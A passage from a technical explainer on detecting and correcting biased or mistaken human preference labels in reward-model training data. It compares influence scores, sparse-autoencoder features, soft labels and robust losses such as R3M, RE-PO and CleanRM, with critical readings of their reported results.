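For the length experiment, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic-HH. In a random 20% of these pairs, they flipped the label wherever the rater had preferred the shorter response, which changed 6.56% of the dataset. For the sycophancy experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5. The researchers then flipped labels where the chosen response was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one, which changed 4.17% of another 15,000 pairs.

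The validation sets contained pairs with the opposite tendency. The "Concise" set had 2,629 pairs in which the rater chose the shorter response, and the "Less Sycophantic" set had 171 pairs in which the rater chose the less sycophantic one. The sets were targeted, but their labels came from the original raters, so experts had not checked them.

The detector flags the pairs with the highest influence scores. The table gives the AUROC for separating planted errors from untouched pairs, where random guessing scores 0.5.

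| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low model confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation set (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Ranking the pairs by low confidence in the label gives the same order as ranking them by high loss, and it did little better than guessing. At equal false positive rates, influence scores also caught more planted length errors than GPT-4o, by 5.3 points, and Gemini-1.5-Pro, by 25.6. For sycophancy, the leads were 14.8 points over GPT-4o and 11.9 over Gemini. Both judges saw three worked examples before picking the more helpful response, and giving Gemini up to 50 didn't help. Current judges may well do better.

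The comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is to flag every pair whose chosen response is longer. Every planted length error favours the longer response, so this rule would catch them all. It would also flag roughly 60% to 70% of the other pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.65 to 0.70. Influence scores outperform this rule, but by a smaller margin than they outperform the four detectors in the table.

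An AUC of 0.8 also leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 80% of the planted length errors, or about 790 pairs, the detector also has to flag about 4,700 other pairs, so only one flagged pair in seven is a planted error. For sycophancy, it is about one in 16. Some of the other flagged pairs may be real mistakes that were already in Anthropic-HH.

### Flagged pairs in the original data

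Min and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original labels. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, compared the two responses in each of the 100 pairs with the highest influence scores and in each of 100 random pairs. They did not know which response the original rater had chosen.

| Pairs reviewed | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
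| Length: random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one flagged pair, the user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The rater preferred a long answer about an app for getting a jump-start over a short one that suggested calling the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

Influence scores concentrate wrong labels near the top of the list, though the advantage is smaller for sycophancy, where a third of the labels in the random sample were also wrong. The 100 flagged pairs make up less than 1% of the training data, so they can't show how many biased labels are further down the list. Flipping all 100 pairs flagged for length would have corrected 47 labels but made 38 correct ones wrong, so an auditor would do better to send these pairs to a careful rater.

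The researchers also flipped the highest-scoring labels in the dataset with planted length errors, then retrained the reward model. The table shows its accuracy on validation pairs.

| Training labels | Rater chose the shorter response | Rater chose the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Top 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| Top 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% |
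| Top 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Without planted errors | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Flipping 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on the shorter responses above the level reached without planted errors. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra flips removed biases already present in Anthropic-HH. The falling accuracy in the other column is also consistent with a new bias towards short answers. The first column uses the same Concise pairs that determined which labels to flip, so some improvement there was almost guaranteed.

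Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each column, is between 47% and 49% in every row, which is no better than guessing. The length results are therefore poor evidence that retraining improved the reward model. The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Accuracy across both kinds of pair rose from 64% to 70% after the largest number of flips, but this was measured on only 321 pairs, over half of which had been used to choose the flips. A developer repeating this test should keep some trusted pairs out of the influence calculation, including pairs in which the longer or more agreeable response is better.

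### Choosing the validation pairs

The validation set defines what counts as harm, so a poor choice can reverse the result. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with pairs in which the rater had chosen the longer response, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Most planted errors now looked helpful, because they pushed the reward model in the same direction as the validation pairs. The two figures add up to almost exactly 1, which suggests the scores depended much more on which response was longer than on which was better. With a mixture of both kinds of pairs, the method still found some planted errors, but less reliably than with the Concise set.

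The set can be small. Averaged over five random draws, performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy, which is few enough for experts to label carefully.

The trusted pairs need to resemble the training data. When 145 concise pairs from HelpSteer2 replaced those from Anthropic-HH, the AUC for length errors was only 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and range from a bare "c#" to multi-step instructions, while Anthropic-HH's are mostly plain questions. HelpSteer2's responses also come from a newer model. An auditor should therefore draw the trusted pairs from the dataset under suspicion, even if a better-labelled public dataset is available.

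### Correcting the labeller

Influence scores might also help a labeller see which criteria they are getting wrong. Min and colleagues simulated this with two labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Both used HelpSteer2's human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but gave them different weights. Alice valued correctness most and counted verbosity against a response. Bob had five alternative sets of weights, most of which greatly overvalued complexity and verbosity.

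Bob labelled 8,218 training pairs, and about 73% of his labels matched those Alice would have given. Alice labelled only 432 validation pairs. The researchers calculated how much each of Bob's labels influenced the loss on Alice's pairs, then split his labels at the median into a helpful half and a harmful half. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the halves using the four ratings, and gave Bob the classifier's weights.

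Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points, while the same procedure based on distance from the validation set lowered it. The reward model trained on his labels became only 2.2 points more accurate. The simulation also assumes that both labellers rate every response identically on all four criteria, and that Bob can absorb a correction based on thousands of scores. A real rater would probably look at a few dozen of the most harmful examples, and no one tested whether that works.

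### Discovering biases that nobody has named

Nobody can build a validation set against a bias they haven't thought of. Researchers have recently begun to search for such biases with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can interpret. An activation is a long list of numbers that represents a text inside a network, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary of features:

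z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

Here x is the activation, z holds the strength of each feature, and TopK sets all but the K largest strengths to zero. Training adjusts W, D and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable. A language model can then describe a feature after reading the texts that activate it most.

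*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to preference data without a reward model. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtract one response's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) from the other's, and train the autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature from five examples. A second model then uses the description to label new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those labels correlate with the feature's actual strength in those pairs.

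Finally, they estimate how strongly each feature predicts the rater's choice, using a logistic regression that controls for the difference in word count. Across seven datasets, the features captured about two thirds of a full reward model's predictive signal. They also matched 60.4% of the reasons annotators wrote for their choices, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

In the public voting data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the strongest feature was refusal, which lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. The refused requests were often harmful, and voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points, so a reward model might learn to penalise all uncertainty, even when it is justified.

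The most surprising result came from Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, where emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The annotators had good reason to reject those responses, but a reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant. The dataset needs more prompts for which sustainability matters; correcting individual labels would not help, because they are already right.

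Movva and colleagues also tested a repair by flipping the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then training a reward model on the modified data. The model's accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, while its performance on other subjects did not change significantly. The voters meant their choices, so these flips replace a real preference with the developer's standard. The developer should also check that the new model doesn't reward refusals of harmless requests.

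The method's thirty-two features can't cover every rare bias. Embeddings are also unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so the researchers left out mathematics, coding and other questions with objective answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead uses a language model to summarise the preferences in a dataset as written principles. Movva and colleagues' method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as this alternative, which also missed the LMArena voters' preference for complying with harmful requests.

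### Features inside a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for features in the reward model itself. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to the models' internal activations. If h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total activation on the chosen and rejected responses, its contrast score is

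s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o read examples of the highest-contrast features and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features with the top rating and used them to score how strongly each pair favours the safer response.

They tested these scores by both damaging and cleaning the data. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench.

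| Change to the training data | Safety | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Flip 5% at random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Flip 5% chosen by reward gap | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Flip 5% chosen by safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |
| Remove 4% at random | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Remove 4% chosen by reward gap | 94.5% | 91.9% |
| Remove 4% chosen by safety features | 96.5% | 90.9% |

Reversing the pairs that the features picked out harmed safety far more than random flips did and left general chat intact, so the features locate the pairs that teach safety. The evidence for cleaning is weaker. Cleaning gained 1.6 points for this model and 1.9 for the smaller one, but both figures come from the best of five removal rates. The researchers also tried 11 variants of the method on the smaller model, changing settings such as the network layer or the number of features. At the same 4% removal rate,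 three variants left safety slightly lower than no cleaning did.

A low safety score doesn't always indicate a wrong label. One user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the rater rightly chose writing advice over a refusal to help with poisoning living things. The pair scored −1.39 because the rejected response contained the refusal. Removing many such pairs could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals.

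SAFER also discards any high-contrast feature that GPT-4o rates as irrelevant to safety. That suits its purpose, but an auditor looking for unknown biases should read the discarded features first, because a feature that separates chosen from rejected safety responses but has no connection to safety may well be a shortcut.

### Testing whether a feature causes the score

Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them. A reward model can learn a feature that is only correlated, but the right repair depends on what caused the choices. For instance, if voters disliked refusals mainly because they were curt, flipping those labels would also teach the reward model to favour curt answers.

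To test whether a feature causes a rater's choice, a researcher would have to show raters versions of a response that differ only in that feature. Testing whether it causes a reward model's score is easier, because the researcher can change the feature inside the network. Shi and colleagues multiplied the strength of one safety feature by five and scored the same responses again. The chosen responses gained an average of 1.04 points across 20 safety pairs, but only 0.02 across 20 general chat pairs.

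The gain on the safety pairs is direct evidence that the feature affects the score. The chat result is less informative, because multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero. The test also covered only one feature, at a strength that may never occur in real text. A stronger test would also set the feature to zero and apply the same changes to unrelated features of similar strength.

Another option is to build the reward model so that each feature's contribution is visible. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, place a sparse autoencoder halfway through a language model, discard the later layers, and calculate the reward as a weighted sum:

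r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

If feature i has strength zᵢ and weight wᵢ, it contributes exactly wᵢzᵢ to the reward, and changing wᵢ affects only the responses in which the feature is active. We can therefore tell which features produce the score, but not what they represent. A language model writes the descriptions, and a feature it describes as "detailed explanation" might actually respond to length. We can test the description by editing the response. If the description is right, adding detail without adding words should strengthen the feature and raise the reward, while adding filler should do neither.

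To show that particular training pairs taught the model to reward the feature, a researcher has to go beyond these interventions by changing the pairs, retraining the model and repeating the single-property test. If removing the pairs with the highest influence scores cuts the reward for padding from 0.3 points to 0.1, while removing the same number of random pairs leaves it near 0.3, the high-influence pairs caused most of the bias. Retraining is practical at a small scale. Shi and colleagues trained all the reward models for their own method, with original, damaged and cleaned data, in about 150 hours of computing time on a single consumer graphics card.

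## Reweighting feedback instead of discarding it

Many flagged preference labels are right, so removing every suspect pair also discards correct feedback. In the earlier filtering example, filtering removed 780 wrong labels and 1,740 correct ones. Reweighting keeps the pairs and changes how much each one counts in the reward model's training loss. It can lower the influence of a doubtful label or raise the influence of a rare label that contradicts a bias. But these two aims often require opposite changes to the same pair's weight.

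### The weighted loss

If pair i has reward gap gᵢ and weight wᵢ, the weighted loss is

loss = Σ wᵢ × [−ln σ(gᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ.

A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset three times. A weight of 0 removes it, so the removal filters in PrefCleanBench are special cases of this formula. With a second weight on the loss for the reversed label, −ln σ(−g), the formula also covers flipping and two other treatments.

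| Treatment of a pair | Factor on the given label's loss | Factor on the reversed label's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 |
| Flipping | 0 | 1 |
| Soft label with 10% doubt | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Correction for 20% random error | 1.33 | −0.33 |

Choosing the weights is hard. In an earlier example, 80% of careful judgements favoured a shorter answer, but length bias cut its share of the labels to 44%. Giving every label that favours a longer answer a weight of 0.2 brings the shorter answer's weighted share back to 80%. But if the longer answer in some other pair rightly has 80% of the labels, the same weight cuts its share to 44%, which is an equally large bias towards short answers. Each label's weight therefore has to depend on how likely that particular label is to be wrong.

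### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the rater's choice with a probability, such as a 90% chance that response A is better. The loss on that pair is then lowest when the reward model also predicts 90%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the two responses' reward scores. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Label smoothing uses soft labels with the same amount of doubt for every pair. This limits the damage from any one wrong label but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

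In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set the amount of doubt separately for each pair. They averaged the reward gap across the ten reward models described earlier, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn that average into a probability, which became the soft label. The pair about studying for a test had an average gap of −5.86, so its soft label gives the rater's choice only a 0.3% chance of being better, which almost reverses the original label. In another pair, both responses asked a user who wanted a running routine what kind they had in mind. The average gap was 0.0027, so the soft label is 50%, and training on the pair pushes the new model to score the two responses equally.

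Wang and colleagues report that this stabilised reinforcement learning and improved the resulting policy. However, the target depends only on the first ten models' scores, so the rater's label affects the new model only through the training of those ten. If they had learned to score longer answers higher, the soft labels would train the new model to do the same, and would reverse some of the correct labels that favoured shorter answers.

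### Correcting for random errors

If labels flip at random and the engineer knows the error rate e, a different formula removes the effect of the errors on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e).

At e = 0.2, the factors are 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 and −0.2 / 0.6 = −0.33. To see why this works, suppose A is the better response, and let a be the loss on a label for A and b the loss on a label for B. The rater gives the right label 80% of the time, which contributes 1.33a − 0.33b, and the wrong one 20% of the time, which contributes 1.33b − 0.33a. The average is

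0.8 × (1.33a − 0.33b) + 0.2 × (1.33b − 0.33a) = a.

The terms in b cancel, leaving the loss on a correct label. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the quantity it estimates.

The proof holds only if the error rate is the same for every pair. In the example dataset with length bias, one label in five is wrong overall (e = 0.2), but raters err on 60% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better and on none of the others. The correction turns a response's share of the labels, q, into an effective share of (q − e) / (1 − 2e). With random errors, the better response has 80% of the labels, and the correction restores its share to 100%. With length bias, a better but shorter response has only 40%, and the correction lowers its share to 33%. The formula treats the majority as right and the minority as noise, so it strengthens the error when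 the majority is wrong.

Even when errors are random, dividing by 1 − 2e amplifies chance variation. To match the precision of clean labels, a closely divided pair needs about 2.8 times as many labels at an error rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The corrected loss on a single pair also has no minimum. With e = 0.2 and a gap of 10 in favour of the given label, the loss is about −3.3, and it falls by another third of a point for each further point of gap. A network that can fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering the loss by making its scores more extreme, unless something else limits them.

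The engineer also has to estimate the error rate. If 68% of labels favour a response, perhaps 80% of careful judges would prefer it and a fifth of the labels were flipped, or perhaps 68% would prefer it and no labels were flipped. *CleanRM* notes that noisy labels alone are generally not enough to identify error rates that vary from example to example. Agreement between raters is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that crowdworkers agree about 60% to 70% of the time. Random errors at rates between 18% and 28% would produce that much disagreement on pairs with a clear answer, but differences in taste could produce it too.

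In practice the global correction has a mixed record. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested rDPO, a version of DPO with an unbiased loss that assumes a known global error rate, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. After adjustment for answer length, rDPO's win rate was 28.1% with the language model Mistral-7B, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO, and 37.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 40.8%. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and nobody knows the true error rate in the training data.

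### Judging each label by the model's predictions

R3M and RE-PO estimate the reliability of each label separately, and both start from the gap that the current model assigns to the pair.

R3M comes from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024). It adds a term δᵢ to the Bradley-Terry formula for each pair, so the probability of the given label becomes σ(gᵢ + δᵢ), and it adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| to the loss. A large δᵢ accounts for the label as a rater's mistake, which leaves less need to change the scores to fit it. The penalty keeps most of these terms at zero, which is why the method calls them sparse. For a given gap, the best value is

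δᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − gᵢ, 0).

With λ = 0.2, δᵢ is zero for any gap gᵢ above 1.39. Below that, δᵢ makes up the difference, so σ(gᵢ + δᵢ) stays at 0.8. In the ordinary loss, a pair pushes its gap towards the given label with strength 1 − σ(gᵢ). R3M caps that strength at λ, so a pair with a gap of −3 pushes with strength 0.2 instead of 0.95. A pair with a gap of 0, where the model scores both responses equally, also pushes with strength 0.2.

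Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards converge on the true ones even if the errors are deliberate, provided the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For instance, a dataset of 10,000 labels might contain 100 wrong ones, and a dataset of a million might contain 1,000. A bias that affects a fixed share of labels, such as 20%, breaks this assumption, and the bound on the error stops shrinking however much data the developer collects.

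Their experiments tested more than random flips. In three simulated robot tasks, artificial raters made three kinds of error: more mistakes on close comparisons, mistakes on the clearest comparisons, and "myopic" choices that gave too much weight to the end of each movement sequence. The third kind is systematic. Although some error bars overlapped, R3M beat ordinary training on average over ten runs in every setting except the mildest version of the second kind, where 6.25% of labels were wrong.

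The language experiments did not include a planted systematic error. On the original HH-RLHF labels, R3M combined with DPO won 63.5% of comparisons with the starting model, and ordinary DPO won 57.2%, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Each figure had an uncertainty of three to four points. On summarisation, R3M won 62.3% and DPO won 60.0%, while a simple filter that removed pairs with small learned gaps reached 63.2% but used twice as much compute. R3M treated only 1.2% of the dialogue labels as outliers, far below the earlier estimates of error in HH-RLHF. It also beat DPO when the researchers flipped a further 10% or 20% of labels at random.

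RE-PO applies the idea behind Dawid-Skene, but compares each rater with the model being trained instead of with other raters. If p = σ(g) is the model's probability for the given label and η is the rater's estimated reliability, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

The method then trains on a soft label with weights w and 1 − w, and updates each rater's reliability to the average w of that rater's labels. The log-odds of w are the gap plus the log-odds of η. For a rater who is right 90% of the time, the log-odds of η are about 2.2, so w falls below one half only when the gap is below about −2.2.

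The table shows how strongly a pair pushes its gap towards the given label under each loss. The settings are illustrative.

| Reward gap | Ordinary loss | Soft label, 10% doubt | Correction for 10% random error | R3M, λ = 0.2 | RE-PO, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
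| +4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The global correction increases the effect of every label on training, including the wrong ones, and relies on opposing effects to cancel out. R3M and RE-PO reduce the effect of labels that the model contradicts. In Cao and colleagues' formula, w is always greater than σ(g) as long as η is above 50%, so even a pair with a low w still moves the scores slightly towards its label. This is weaker than their claim that a low w reverses the direction of training, since only other pairs can move the scores the other way.

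On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. It generally helped three other training algorithms, although plain label smoothing had a better length-adjusted score in two of the eight combinations of algorithm and model. The researchers got the seven-point gain for Mistral by using the settings that scored best. With other starting values for η, or other speeds of updating it, the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%.

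These datasets did not identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person, and only the gap distinguished one label from another. They also trained on MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of its 227 raters, and the adjusted win rate with Llama-3-8B rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. Much of the disagreement in MultiPref appears to reflect different preferences, so some of the raters RE-PO rated less reliable may just have had unusual tastes.

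All the main results use real labels with unknown errors. Cao and colleagues added synthetic noise only to check whether the method recovers a rater's reliability, and its estimates were close. Their proof assumes a model whose probabilities are already correct, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause RE-PO to give wrong labels high weight. Length bias would cause the same failure on a smaller scale. A wrong label that the model has learned, with a gap of +2, gets a w of 98.5%, while a correct label that contradicts the bias, with a gap of −4, gets 14%.

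### Comparing labels with similar examples

Two newer methods use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total work. The classic example is moving piles of earth into holes, where the work depends on how far each load travels.

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, uses optimal transport to match labelled responses to the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between a label and a prediction is the distance between the two responses' embeddings plus the difference between the label and the prediction. It is small when a label fits the predictions for similar responses. Ordinary optimal transport would have to match every label, including the wrong ones, so SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ and leaves out the labels with the largest mismatches. Those labels have zero weight in that round of training, but they can return later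 as the predictions change. The best κ was roughly one minus the error rate, so the engineer again needs to know how much of the feedback is wrong.

SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with those of similar responses more than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues tested it by flipping labels in three datasets and measuring R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that a model's predictions explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² rose from 0.64 with ordinary training to 0.77, and on HelpSteer from 0.09 to 0.31. A version that compared labels with predictions but didn't use the embeddings still achieved over 80% of the gain, so similarity between responses contributed less than being able to leave labels out. Policies trained against the resulting reward models were somewhat safer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.727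 to 0.745.

None of this tests the case where raters share a bias. If they favour padded answers throughout the dataset, similar responses will carry the same wrong labels, and the rare correct label will be the outlier with high loss.

*CleanRM* addresses this by using a trusted set as a reference. It trains a small network to predict, for each response, the chance μ that a good response gets a bad label and the chance ν that a bad response gets a good one. These error rates give an estimate of the true label, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν), where r is 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one. *CleanRM* then uses optimal transport to measure how far these estimates, together with the responses' embeddings, are from the trusted examples, and adjusts the error rates during training to reduce that distance. Finally, it trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss that uses both rates.

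*CleanRM* handles labels on single responses and leaves preference pairs to future work, but the same algebra shows how two error rates could be used to correct length bias. Suppose raters favour the longer answer 60% of the time when the shorter one is better, and never make the opposite mistake.

| The label favours | Factor on the given label's loss | Factor on the reversed label's loss |
|---|---|---|
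| The shorter answer | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| The longer answer | 1 | 0 |

When the shorter answer is better, 40% of labels favour it and 60% favour the longer one. On average, the correction multiplies the loss on the longer answer's label by 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0, and the loss on the correct label by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. This removes the bias on average, even though most of the labels on these pairs were wrong. It does so by giving more weight to the labels that contradict the bias, which are the ones R3M and RE-PO would weaken.

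*CleanRM* kept 5% of the original training labels as the trusted set and flipped the others with a probability that depended on an existing model's prediction for each response. These errors vary with content, which makes the test harder than one with random flips, but they do not represent a recognisable human bias. On HelpSteer, ordinary training gave an R² of −0.19, worse than always predicting the average, while the full method gave 0.34. Replacing the individual error rates with a single global rate reduced the full method's R² to 0.10. The best competing method, which also used the trusted labels, reached 0.29. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² was 0.65 with ordinary training and 0.80 with the full method. Policies trained against the PKU-SafeRLHF models also improved, and the HarmBench score for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

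The corrected loss is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the estimated error rates are the true ones. Estimating them correctly requires trusted examples of every kind of response where the error rate differs, and embeddings that capture the property causing the errors. Five percent is also more than "a few" labels in most projects. It is more than a thousand labels for HelpSteer, the smallest of the three datasets.

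### Mistakes and useful exceptions

A separate line of research gives high-loss examples more weight. It began with classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as recognising waterbirds by the water behind them. A classifier that does this is accurate on average but fails on the few waterbirds photographed on land, so those images have a high loss.

*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common remedies. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) divides the training data into known groups and minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. Just Train Twice needs no group labels. It trains an ordinary model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that spreads the extra weight over several weak groups according to their rank, but they still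 rank groups by accuracy on the given labels.

For a reward model that has learned "longer is better", a correct label favouring a short answer is like the waterbird on land. A label that wrongly favours a short answer can have the same loss. Suppose the rater chose the shorter response in all of 100 high-loss pairs, and that 60 of those labels are mistakes and 40 are correct exceptions to the rule. The table shows the total weight that each policy gives to correct and wrong labels.

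| Policy for the 100 pairs | Total weight on right labels | Total weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 40 | 60 |
| Lower their weight to 0.2 | 8 | 12 |
| Remove them | 0 | 0 |
| Raise their weight to 3 | 120 | 180 |
| Flip their labels | 60 | 40 |

Lowering the weight reduces the harm from the mistakes but also removes most of the evidence against the shortcut. Raising it gives the exceptions more influence, but it also amplifies the mistakes, which outnumber them, so the model may learn to prefer short answers whether or not they are good. Flipping the labels makes most of them right, but it turns all 40 exceptions into further evidence that longer is better. Any rule that depends only on the loss treats all 100 pairs the same, so it cannot change the proportion of right to wrong labels except by reversing it.

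A trusted set adds the missing information because it can show how the 40 pairs differ from the 60. Suppose a check based on trusted examples correctly classifies 80% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. It would keep 32 right labels and 12 wrong ones, and raising the weight of each to 3 would give totals of 96 and 36. An influence score could provide such a check, as long as the shorter response in each trusted pair is also the better one.

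In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this conflict on image classifiers. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. They then randomly flipped some of the training labels.

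| Method | No added errors | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| Label correction from nearest neighbours | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| Weights from a trusted reference set | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

Ordinary training on the unaltered labels scored 62.6%. With 30% of labels flipped, Group DRO scored lower than that, close to chance, even though its training data included each image's group.

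POTER, the method in the last row, chooses weights using the cost of transporting the training data to a reference set, rather than the loss. Jo and colleagues built the reference set from validation images with correct labels, drawn mainly from the two rare combinations. For each training image, they calculated f, the rate at which the transport cost would rise if that image were given more weight. f resembles an influence score, with transport cost in place of validation loss. The image's weight is proportional to e^(−f/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal.

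The calculation compares each image only with reference images of the same labelled class. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" is therefore compared with waterbirds on land and gets a low weight because it looks unlike them, while a correctly labelled waterbird on land gets a high weight because it looks similar. On average, the two rare combinations received 6 and 10 times the weight of a typical image.

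Jo and colleagues also confined the errors to the rare combinations, which is closer to the way raters' biases work. When 60% of those labels were wrong, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 78.3%, while the nearest-neighbour method's fell to 7.5% because it corrects labels using those of similar images, most of which were also wrong.

These results are encouraging for trusted sets, but they come from image and text classifiers, and Jo and colleagues added label errors only to the image datasets. A general-purpose image embedding can distinguish a duck from a sparrow, but a text embedding may not distinguish a concise correct answer from a concise wrong one. The method might therefore recover exceptions to length bias where quality is obvious and miss them where quality depends on a fact. Jo and colleagues also say that handling a group with no trusted examples remains an open problem.

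### When weights lose their effect

Even correct weights may have little effect by the end of training. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights change a deep network's predictions early in training, but that the effect fades over repeated passes through the training data if the network can fit all of it. They studied weights in general, including the importance weights used when a policy has changed since its data were collected.

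The logistic loss helps explain the finding. Once a reward model agrees with every label, each pair's gradient is roughly its weight times e^(−g), where g is the gap between the two responses' rewards, so it shrinks as the gap grows. A pair with a weight of 5 has the same gradient as a pair with a weight of 1 when its gap is larger by ln 5, or about 1.6 points. That difference matters when the gaps are 2 and 3.6. If training continues until they are 20 and 21.6, both pairs have almost the same influence, and the reward model has learned both labels whatever their weights.

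The argument depends on the model being able to fit every label. If the network cannot distinguish two pairs with opposite labels, it cannot fit both, and the example weights determine which label it favors, however long it trains. Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. Reward models usually train for a single pass over the data, so example weights probably matter more for them than in Byrd and Lipton's long training runs.

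Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the data too closely, can restore some of the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found this for L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and for batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. An L2 penalty stops the gaps from growing indefinitely, so the model has to trade one pair's loss against another's, and the weights set the balance. But the effect of a weight of 5 then depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton point out that there is no obvious way to choose that strength.

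A long training run can cancel the effect of giving a pair a small positive weight. Removing the pair avoids this problem, because a pair with zero weight has no effect on training. A soft label also avoids it, because its loss is lowest at a finite reward gap. An engineer who wants to neutralise a label should therefore use one of these methods instead of a small weight. When the aim is to amplify correct exceptions, the engineer can measure the reward model's accuracy on separate trusted pairs during training, and stop training or strengthen the regularisation if the early gain begins to disappear.

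## Which remaining errors optimisation turns into failures

Filtering and reweighting both leave some errors behind, so a reward model fitted to cleaned labels will still overrate some bad responses. How much damage those errors do depends on policy training, which is in effect a search for responses that score well.

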